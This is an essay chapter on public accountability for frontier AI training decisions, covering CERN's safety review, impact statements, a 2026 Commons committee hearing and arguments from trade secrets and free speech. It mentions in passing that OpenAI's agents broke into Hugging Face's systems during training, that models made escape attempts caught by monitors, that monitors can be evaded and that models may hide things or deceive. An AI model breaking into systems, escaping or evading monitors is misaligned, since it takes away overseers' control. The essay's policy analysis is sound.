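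Sancho and Wagner's side lost again on appeal in 2010. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" doesn't entitle anyone to sue, in an opinion that appears in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). They added that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth" could not be blamed on the US government's failure to write an environmental impact statement, because CERN controlled the collider and wasn't properly before the court.

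A similar suit over a training run would fail for the first reason, because the federal government neither funds nor controls the run. The objection about speculative fear might be easier to answer, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But a person worried about extinction would still have to convince a judge that the threat was credible before the company had to produce the evidence that might show whether it was.

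CERN had published its own safety review anyway. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied mainly on cosmic rays, which are particles from space that have been striking the Earth for billions of years. Some have more energy than the collider can produce, so if such collisions could destroy a planet, they should already have destroyed the Earth. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence about black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and they have survived too.

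Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, so they had an interest in the answer. CERN had a committee of 20 outside scientists check the review. Five of them studied it in detail, and the whole committee endorsed their findings. Any physicist could examine the argument, because it rested on published astronomy rather than company secrets. That makes it a much better public reason than most AI companies have given, even though no court required it.

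However, the review didn't have to say how much risk would be acceptable, because it concluded that there was none. The physicist Adrian Kent showed why this matters in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), about an earlier collider on Long Island. One group of physicists had calculated from astronomical evidence that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 50 million, which sounds reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, it still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths:

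6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120

This was an upper limit, and the true risk may have been zero. The collider's official reviewers thought theory alone ruled out a disaster, as they explained in their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. But few people would approve a physics experiment they expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that matching ordinary policy on radiation hazards would require the chance of catastrophe to be at most about 1 in a quadrillion per year.

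An AI developer can't use CERN's argument, because frontier models have no natural counterpart that has existed safely for billions of years. It also can't claim that the risk is zero when its own chief executive says otherwise. It would have to defend a particular level of risk, which CERN avoided doing.

### Algorithmic impact assessments

Several governments have adapted impact statements to software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a computer system to make or help make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa. Officials answer a long questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and the resulting score puts the system in one of four levels. At the highest level, where the effects may be irreversible, a human must make the final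 decision and the department needs special approval to run the system. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

A system that scores 51% to 75% of the maximum is at level three, but the department can deduct 15% of the score if it has taken most of the listed precautions. A score of 58% then becomes about 49%, which moves the system down to level two and relaxes some of the requirements. This may be reasonable for visas, but it would be a poor way to assess a training run, because adding up points can make a tiny chance of an enormous disaster look like a moderate chance of inconvenience. The directive also doesn't cover private companies, except when a department uses their software.

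The legal scholar Andrew Selbst suggested impact statements for predictive policing software in 2017. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst asked what would happen if private companies had to write such assessments. The first aim of requiring them is to make companies think about harm early enough to prevent it. Selbst expected companies to fall short of this, because a company that wants to avoid lawsuits and launch on time will tend to turn a vague duty into a form its lawyers can complete. The second aim is to record what the company knew and why it made its choices. Selbst was more hopeful about this, since regulators could learn from even imperfect records and write better rules.

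An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that companies lack independence and that their internal routines can filter out information about risk that a regulator needs. It also argues that harm often comes from how a system interacts with its surroundings. Hurricane Katrina, for example, killed nearly 1,400 people because levees broke and public services had been neglected. The essay therefore proposes that companies deploying AI assess particular uses rather than systemic risks. That makes sense for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but no one knows the particular uses of a frontier model until after the training run, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before the company had a product to deploy.

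### A statement for a training run

If a legislature required impact statements for frontier training runs, each would need at least the following:

1. A description of the run, including its size and purpose, the abilities the company expects the model to gain, and the tools and networks the model could reach during training.
2. A comparison with real alternatives, such as a smaller run, a delay until security improves, or no run at all. If the company thinks a rival would go ahead regardless, it should give its evidence.
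3. Forecasts that could turn out to be wrong, with numbers and dates.
4. The worst outcome with a credible path from the run, an estimate of its probability, and the chance that the estimate itself is mistaken.
5. An account of who would bear the danger and who would benefit, including people in other countries.
6. The safeguards the company promises to use, and the results that would make it stop.
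7. A written reason why the remaining risk is acceptable, after the company has adopted every feasible safeguard.

The last item comes from California's law, and without it the statement would only have to be informed. The company should write the document, as in Europe, and a public authority should publish a reasoned conclusion before the run begins. Even the one-year review that American sponsors can now pay for would be too slow, since developers release several models a year.

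Writing impact statements in stages can save time. The Forest Service first assessed whether Sandy Butte should have a ski resort at all, and planned to review the detailed design later. NEPA also lets agencies reuse a broad statement for up to five years if nothing important has changed. A developer could write one full statement for a generation of models and a short supplement for each training run, though the full statement would go out of date within months. The developer would also need to update its forecasts during training, because some of a model's abilities become apparent only then.

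Afterwards, the company should publish its forecasts next to the results, so that nobody has to reconstruct them years later, as Culhane and his colleagues did. If it predicted at most one escape attempt in 10,000 test runs and its monitors caught 40, the company should begin its next statement by explaining the difference.

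## Parliamentary questioning

A developer could bury its explanation for a failed forecast in a long document, but someone questioning the company in person could interrupt and ask which safeguard had failed. Parliaments have long made governments answer in person to opponents who can keep asking. In the autumn of 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons tried this with four AI companies.

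### Why ministers have to answer

By convention, British ministers sit in Parliament, usually in the elected House of Commons and sometimes in the unelected House of Lords. They therefore work alongside the people who question them. Members of the Commons can also bring the government down, because it needs the support of a majority there to stay in office.

The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, also requires them to give Parliament accurate information and correct any mistakes as soon as they can. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. In April 2018 Amber Rudd, the home secretary, told a committee of MPs that her department had no targets for removing illegal immigrants. Leaked documents showed that it did, and Rudd resigned within days, saying that she had misled the committee inadvertently.

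The prime minister decides whether a minister has broken the code, so a minister who gives a false answer doesn't always lose their job. But the Commons can also investigate. In 2023 its Committee of Privileges concluded that Boris Johnson, while prime minister, had deliberately misled MPs about parties in Downing Street during the pandemic. Johnson had already left Parliament after seeing the committee's findings in advance.

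Sam Altman has no ministerial post to lose. If he gave MPs a false answer, OpenAI's directors might dismiss him, but the MPs couldn't.

### Oral questions, written questions and hearings

Ministers from each department answer oral questions in the Commons about once every five weeks, and the prime minister does so every Wednesday when the House is sitting. MPs usually give notice of an opening question but not of the follow-up, so a minister has to know the subject. The exchanges are short and partisan and rarely go into detail. AI companies do come up. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the prime minister acknowledged the technology's risks in September after a question about Anthropic.

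Written questions are better for getting facts on the record. Each day, an MP can ask up to five that name the date on which the minister should reply. The answers are public, so anyone can compare them with what the minister said before.

MPs cannot put either kind of question to a private company. They can ask ministers only about matters for which the government is responsible, so an MP who wants to know why OpenAI restarted its training runs can ask only what ministers know about it. Chi Onwurah's letter about the Hugging Face break-in, written for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had the same weakness because it went to the minister for AI. She asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before deploying them, but even a frank minister could have told her only what officials had learned from the companies.

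Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs that take evidence and publish reports, can question companies directly. Most follow the work of one government department, but they can invite anyone and can spend an hour or more on a subject. Nobody can use what witnesses tell a committee against them in a British court. This helps former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements, although an American court might not apply the same protection.

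### Summons and contempt

Most witnesses come because a committee invites them. If someone refuses, the committee can formally order them to attend, since the Commons has given it the power to send for "persons, papers and records". Disobeying that order can be a contempt of Parliament. In 2011 Rupert Murdoch, whose reporters had hacked people's phones, declined to appear on the date a committee had chosen, but came after an official served him with a summons.

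A witness who keeps refusing to give evidence faces little penalty. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and it is doubtful whether it could do either today. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the EU referendum, refused to give evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which was investigating disinformation. The whole House then ordered him to agree to attend, and he refused again. In April 2019 the Commons found him in contempt and admonished him by passing a motion, and in July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

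The same committee wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg repeatedly declined, and Facebook sent its chief technology officer, who by the committee's count failed to give full answers on about 40 points. In November 2018 politicians from nine countries gathered in London to question Zuckerberg together, and photographed his empty chair. Richard Allan, a Facebook policy executive, answered instead. The committee later wrote that Zuckerberg had shown contempt for Parliament, but he lived in California, where a British summons has no force.

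Zuckerberg did meet leaders of the European Parliament that May. They asked all their questions first and he replied at the end, so he could choose which ones to answer. Several of the leaders complained that he had skipped the hardest ones.

The committee had more success with Facebook's papers, but only because someone who had copies happened to visit London. Ted Kramer, the founder of the American app company Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained some of its internal emails, which the court had sealed. When he came to London in November 2018, the committee ordered him to hand them over. Officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or prison, and he gave in. The committee published about 250 pages, some of which showed Facebook staff discussing which companies should keep special access to data about users' friends.

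In 2022 the Committee of Privileges proposed making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. That Parliament ended in 2024 without passing such a law.

In the United States, anyone who defies a valid subpoena from a congressional committee can go to prison for up to a year. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for refusing to cooperate with the inquiry into the attack on the Capitol.

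Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena for documents. Backpage, a classified ads website, refused to give a Senate subcommittee documents on how it screened ads for signs of sex trafficking. In 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to take it to court. The Senate won, and the documents showed that the company had removed words suggesting that children were for sale and then published the ads. Backpage closed its adult section just before the subcommittee's hearing.

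Congress could compel testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI far more easily than Parliament can, because both companies are American. But the majority party normally controls subpoenas, so a committee may not issue one if its leaders don't want the information. If a witness commits contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Altman and Amodei both testified to the Senate in 2023 without a subpoena.

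### Whether questions get answers

A witness who turns up may still not answer. In *Can't Answer? Won't Answer?* (2020), Peter Bull and Will Strawson found that Theresa May, as prime minister, gave explicit replies to only a small minority of the questions the leader of the opposition asked her at the weekly question session. Those sessions are partly performance, and committees usually get better answers because their members can return to a point.

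Listeners often don't notice when a speaker evades a question. The psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), showed people a mock political debate in which a candidate answered a different question from the one the moderator had asked. When the two subjects were similar, viewers usually failed to notice. They also preferred a fluent answer to the wrong question over a halting answer to the right one. They noticed more evasions when the text of the question stayed on the screen, so there is good reason to put important questions to AI companies in writing as well as in person.

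British politicians have had mixed results with their questions about AI. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week. He answered a factual question directly, saying that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject but had published a newspaper article about it. On the policy itself, he enclosed the article and wrote that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions, which was a partial answer at best because it ruled nothing out.

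Ministers avoided some other questions. In January a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, examine their latest models before release. The question needed only a yes or no for each company, but Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

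The other example concerns Anthropic's pause. On 30 November David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed the pause with American officials, and whether they had discussed giving the US government the power to halt AI development temporarily. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied three days later that Britain regularly talks to the United States about AI and that foreign ministers had discussed it at a meeting on 9 and 10 November. Amodei didn't announce the pause until 30 November, so that meeting probably didn't cover it. Elmore avoided the question about the pause and came only slightly closer to answering the one about a power to halt development.

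Companies can be just as evasive. In late 2023 a House of Lords committee asked executives from Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall a model found to be unsafe. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that the executives dodged the question almost entirely. The question was especially important for Meta, which had published the weights of its models.

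Even a clear answer may change nothing. In March 2022 P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 sailors without consulting their unions. A week later its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told MPs that the company knew the law required it to consult and chose not to. He kept his job, and nobody prosecuted him or the company.

Questioning worked better with Mike Ashley, the founder of the retailer Sports Direct. Ashley resisted a committee for months before appearing in June 2016, when he admitted that some warehouse workers had in effect earned less than the minimum wage because they had to queue, unpaid, for security searches. The workers later received about £1 million in back pay. Journalists had already exposed the practice and the tax authorities were investigating, so the committee does not deserve all the credit. But the admission had consequences because wage law set a standard that Ashley's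 company had plainly failed to meet. Britain has no comparable standard for the risk of training a frontier model.

### How much committees change policy

Committees can't order a government to act, but governments often take their advice. *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, covers seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations they traced and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but about a third of those for significant policy changes also did.

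Some of this success may be illusory, because a committee can recommend what a department already plans to do, and the researchers couldn't always tell who had persuaded whom. Counting recommendations can also understate a committee's influence. Officials told Benton and Russell that they thought about how they would defend a policy to a committee while they were designing it. Lerner and Tetlock's experiments suggest that the prospect of questioning does the most good at this stage. Hannah White's *Select Committees under Scrutiny* (2015), a study for the Institute for Government, also found that an inquiry can influence a department before the committee recommends anything.

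This research is about governments. By convention, a department replies to a committee's report within two months, and its ministers will face the same MPs again. A company has no obligation to reply or to return. An AI developer might prepare more carefully if it expected a hearing after every major release, but it would have little reason to do so if it could send someone who had no part in the decision.

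### The hearing of 13 October

Britain's arrangements for testing frontier models were voluntary. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, Byrne's committee published letters inviting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on AI security. Because the letters were only invitations, a company that declined would not have been in contempt, although the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described them as a summons.

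The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced some questions it might ask in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One is whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. Another is whether they would accept a legal duty to report serious incidents, including deception by models and signs that humans were losing control. The committee might also ask what would stop competition from driving down safety standards.

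These are sensible questions for people writing a law, but a company can answer them without justifying any decision it has made. It can say that it supports mandatory testing, for example, without explaining why it released its last model. The MPs could have asked OpenAI something narrower, such as what evidence had convinced it that the research runs it restarted after the Hugging Face break-in were safe, and who had approved them.

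*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the witnesses for 13 October, starting with the companies' critics. At two o'clock the committee was scheduled to hear from Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI, and two other AI researchers, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The four companies would have the next hour, followed by the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants.

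Kokotajlo told the MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He also claimed that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024.

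Hearing the former employees first was clever, because MPs rarely know enough about AI to tell whether a company's answer is complete, and people who have worked at one know what to ask about. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date, and neither Kokotajlo nor Adler was at OpenAI when it decided to restart its research runs.

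No chief executive was on the programme. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith and OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, each company's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Meta sent Rob Sherman, a vice-president for policy, and Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director. In 2023, when Larter worked for Microsoft, the Lords had asked him and Sherman about recalling models. Sherman had also represented Meta before Parliament's human rights committee in February 2026, according to a UK Parliament transcript. At that hearing the companies said they would welcome more consistent regulation around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

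A policy executive can say which laws a company would accept and is probably good at answering politicians, but doesn't normally decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release, or run the tests that decision depends on. Four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes, including the MPs' questions. The transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows that the same committee had put 43 questions to three ministers, including Narayan, in July. Those ministers had at least some authority over the policies they were defending.

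A committee can't formally summon members of either House, so the MPs could not have compelled Anthropic's witness, a member of the Lords, to attend. Facebook's Richard Allan was also a member of the Lords. The committee could have summoned someone else from Anthropic's British office, but the people who decide when to train its models work mainly in California.

Byrne said afterwards that the hearing had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules were needed. Senior officials had also admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. The companies evidently told the committee something about the laws they wanted, and it was useful to learn that they disagreed. But the public learned little about why any of them had accepted a particular risk.

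The next day the committee opened an inquiry with no fixed end date and promised to track commitments and return to unanswered questions. That makes it harder for a company to avoid difficult questions at a hearing by offering to answer in writing later.

### The ten gaps

The committee published its first report 36 days after the hearing, on 18 November. That is very fast compared with the four years that American agencies have often taken to write a major rule. The eleven members of the committee belong to three parties, seven to Labour and two each to the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also known by its parliamentary number, HC 689, they identified ten gaps in Britain's safety rules:

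1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to demand access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment are too weak.
5. Companies don't have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government can't restrict or halt deployment.
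8. Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing weights, are inadequate.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate ways to obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers need more protection.

The first gap makes several of the others harder to close, because officials would need an agreed standard to judge a company's evidence or decide when to halt a model. On the fourth, the MPs wanted controls on what happens inside a company before release, not just on products that British customers can buy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that pre-release stage.

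The committee also suggested five approaches that might have to work together: specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It admitted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to secure a convention in 2027.

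The ten gaps do not specifically include the lack of a duty to give the public reasons. The committee wanted the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for its decisions. If ministers took on that job, MPs could question them about it in the usual ways. Until then, a minister can truthfully reply that the decision to train a model was the company's to make.

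If the government keeps to the usual two months, it will respond by about 18 January 2027. Anthropic may already have started its postponed training run by then.

### The request for the unredacted report

In November the committee went from questioning people to requesting a document, the full version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including the evidence Anthropic had redacted. Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. He gave the company a week to hand over the report or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

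White replied on 4 December, the last day, and refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the company's earlier reason, that the missing passages could help its competitors, and added that they were highly commercially sensitive. White called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with them. White also conceded, as Sam McCandlish had, that the redactions made METR's work hard to check, and said that Anthropic would keep the trade-off under review.

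The committee asked for the report and was clearly refused. White only partly answered its question about the redactions, giving the same general reason for all of them. An MP reading the letter couldn't tell whether a particular redacted passage contained a research method that a rival could copy or a figure that would merely embarrass Anthropic.

White's reason was also a better argument against publishing the material than against showing it to a committee. A rival can't copy a method that only eleven MPs and their staff have read, unless one of them leaks it. Byrne (2026) made this point later the same day in a second letter about METR's report. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee willing to read it in confidence. He added that Anthropic's explanation strengthened the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead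 of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December.

As of 5 December, the request was still open. Byrne had asked politely, without threatening a summons. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could order White, who runs the company's British business, to produce the report. But the head of a national office may not have a copy, and the committee can't enforce its order in San Francisco. If Anthropic defied the order, it would risk bad publicity and perhaps a harder line from the British officials who will write the rules it says it wants. The Commons, however, would probably do no more to White than it did to Cummings.

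## Secrecy, expertise and free speech as limits on the duty

Anthropic told British MPs that the redacted parts of METR's report could help its competitors. Other developers could add that publishing their reasons would help attackers, that outsiders couldn't understand the reasons, or that American law doesn't let a government force companies to state opinions. Each objection is right about some reasons, but none obviously justifies keeping all the reasons for a decision secret.

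### Reasons that would help an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea. A capable physicist might once have needed only the idea of making a bomb by splitting atoms to work out the rest. Even published facts can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because attackers have many ways to do harm and don't know which would work best.

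Suppose a developer has a model that can find flaws in the software hospitals use, and decides to let its staff work with it. The company concludes that the risk is acceptable. It argues that monitors would stop the model before it reached a hospital's computers, and that the software's makers are already fixing the flaws. The technical detail includes the flaws themselves and exactly how the monitors work. An attacker would mainly want that detail, while a nurse whose hospital may run the software needs the conclusion and the argument. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it told the public that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, without saying what the flaws were.

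Sometimes publishing the argument is dangerous too. If a company wrote that its monitors miss attacks spread over several days, it would be telling attackers how to evade the monitors. It could instead say that the monitors have a serious weakness, that a regulator knows what it is, and that the company expects to fix it by March.

A conclusion is rarely dangerous by itself, though Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. A company that announced a model able to design its own successor would tell every rival that this was achievable. That might justify briefly delaying the announcement, but not withholding the result from the public indefinitely.

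Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Hospitals also can't protect themselves from a danger nobody has told them about. A company should therefore remove particular passages rather than whole arguments, and say what kind of harm each one could cause.

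### Secrets that would help a rival

Information that helps an enemy attack people endangers the public. Losing a trade secret to a competitor usually hurts only the company that lost it, but AI developers say that losing theirs would also endanger the public, because if a rival learns how to train models faster, everyone will face more powerful models sooner and have less time to prepare.

The argument that disclosure would help rivals is a good one if a rival could use the information and doesn't already have it. A method for speeding up research would qualify. The fact that research has sped up probably wouldn't, because a rival couldn't learn from it how to do the same, although knowing it might make the rival hurry. The rival's gain must also endanger the public. A better way to detect deceptive models might be worth a lot of money, but people would be safer if every developer had it.

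Even when publishing material would be dangerous, the company has to explain why nobody outside it can read the material in confidence. Anthropic did not explain this in its reply to the MPs.

Bostrom imagines a country with far better weapons than its enemies. The larger its lead, the faster its secrets may leak, so inventing the next weapon early might not extend the lead. It might only bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. A leading AI developer can face the same problem, because researchers change jobs and foreign governments try to steal files. If it believes its methods would be dangerous in other hands, it should ask how long it can keep them secret. If it can do so for only a few months, it has a reason to slow down as well as to redact.

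### Monsanto's pesticide data

Companies can also claim that their secrets are property. American law partly accepts this, and the leading case concerns safety information.

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first give the Environmental Protection Agency data on its dangers. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such data. Rules that Congress revised in 1978 let the agency use one company's data to assess a later applicant's product, and let it publish some of the data. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A lower court agreed and blocked the rules.

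In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that safety data could be property if state law protected them as a trade secret. But whether the government had taken that property depended largely on what it had promised. From 1972 to 1978 the government had promised by law to keep trade secrets confidential, so it might owe Monsanto compensation for publishing data submitted in those years. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the Environmental Protection Agency might publish them and submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products. Even for the earlier data, it could sue for payment but couldn't stop publication.

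The government's lawyer, Rex Lee (1984), had presented the law as a bargain in which companies could market dangerous chemicals and the public learned something about the dangers in return. Justice Blackmun's opinion also distinguished two ways publication can cost a company money. A competitor may copy the data, which destroys the value of the secret. Or customers may learn that the product is harmful and stop buying it, which costs the company sales but takes no trade secret. By the same reasoning, a developer could claim a property right in its training methods, but hardly in the fact that its model deceives people.

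The company has to get something from the bargain, however. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes, and the lead opinion said that the state had given the manufacturers no special benefit in return. A legislature that wants AI developers to reveal valuable secrets would therefore do best to announce the rule in advance and attach it to a permission that the developers need. Developers currently need no permission to train a model or use it internally, so the government has little to offer in exchange.

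### Reasons that only experts can follow

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her 2002 BBC lectures on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that people may "massage the truth" when they know that everything they write will become public. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that the damage can go further, because experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't assess. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, its movements and the way it makes eye contact. If doctors have to justify everything to people without their training, some will invent reasons and others will do only what they can easily defend. Eventually they may stop using their trained judgement and aim at whatever outsiders find easy to check.

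One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which rates American charities for donors and long relied heavily on how little each charity spent on its own running costs. Donors could understand this measure, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to do the work well. Another is the US State Department, which judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would appear to be doing worse.

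Something similar could happen at an AI company. A researcher who has worked with a model for weeks might suspect that it is hiding something, although it passes every test. The company might release the model anyway, because test results are much easier to defend in public than a researcher's suspicion. It might also start training models mainly to pass the tests that outsiders know about.

A sensible duty would allow for the researcher's suspicion. The duty applies to decisions that expose people to danger, so a company should be free to hold a model back on a hunch. If it releases the model anyway, it can say that an experienced employee objected and explain why it overruled her. Anyone can understand that explanation, even if nobody outside the company can judge whether she was right.

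Nguyen still thinks aggressive scrutiny may be necessary when the stakes are very high and there is good reason to suspect bias. Scrutiny is also easier to justify when the experts' knowledge covers only part of the decision. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its designers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, but machine-learning experts aren't experts on fairness. They also have no special knowledge of how much danger the nurse in Leeds should have to accept. A developer can ask her to rely on its engineers' estimate of a risk, but it needs to tell her in plain words why the risk is worth taking.

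People can judge some experts by their results instead of their reasons, and can trust engineers whose bridges stay up without understanding engineering. Nguyen considers judging by results less intrusive than examining experts' reasoning, but with a catastrophe the results would come too late. Outsiders can learn something from near misses, and otherwise have to examine the reasoning.

### Readers with enough time and experience

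O'Neill shares Nguyen's worry but wants to improve accountability rather than reduce it. Those who must account for their work should do so to people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it". O'Neill thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. We trust doctors who keep other patients' secrets, and we don't trust a stranger more because he sends us a thousand pages we can't check. To place trust sensibly, people need to trace a particular claim to its source and have some way to test it.

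Having experts review the evidence doesn't remove the need to inform the public. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* described consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them. The signature protects the hospital from lawsuits, but the form doesn't help patients decide whether to trust the doctor. A 300-page safety report on a new model may have much the same effect. O'Neill warned against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", so whoever reads the full evidence has to report on it in terms that other people can use.

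Nguyen replies that relying on expert regulators raises the same problem again, because the public must then decide whether to trust the regulators. Some regulators may hope for a well-paid job in the industry. The people who best understand a developer's work are often former or future colleagues of its staff, and the closer they are to the company, the less reason the public has to trust them.

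This is true, but trusting a reader can still be better than trusting the company. The reader doesn't earn money from the launch, and a second reader can check the first. If a regulator chose one reader and a parliamentary committee chose the other, a company would find it harder to win over both.

### Forced speech in American law

A company may have a moral duty that the law can't enforce. The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

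- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law tells someone what to say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** also applies to commercial speech and is the easiest to pass. The law can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this reasonably serves a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

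The last test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might have to pay other costs of the case. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made the test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to tell visitors that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortions. The notice was true, but the Court held that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Lower courts have since disagreed about how controversial a required disclosure can be. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have struck down warnings that the weedkiller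 glyphosate may cause cancer because scientists dispute the risk, and scientists dispute the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as much.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more directly relevant to a duty to justify. The case concerned a California law requiring social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and other contested subjects. The Ninth Circuit decided that these reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, though it suggested that the state could make companies publish their terms of service and existing policies. The same year, it also blocked a law requiring online businesses to assess the risk of children seeing harmful material, because businesses would have to "opine" on that risk. Those assessments were for state officials, who had to keep them confidential, so sending a justification to a regulator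 instead of the public may not avoid the free speech problem.

The first big test of these limits for AI is a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law would reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). In March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, and the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for the state to meet than *Zauderer*, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually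 win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the decision, and that the court had not ruled ten days later.

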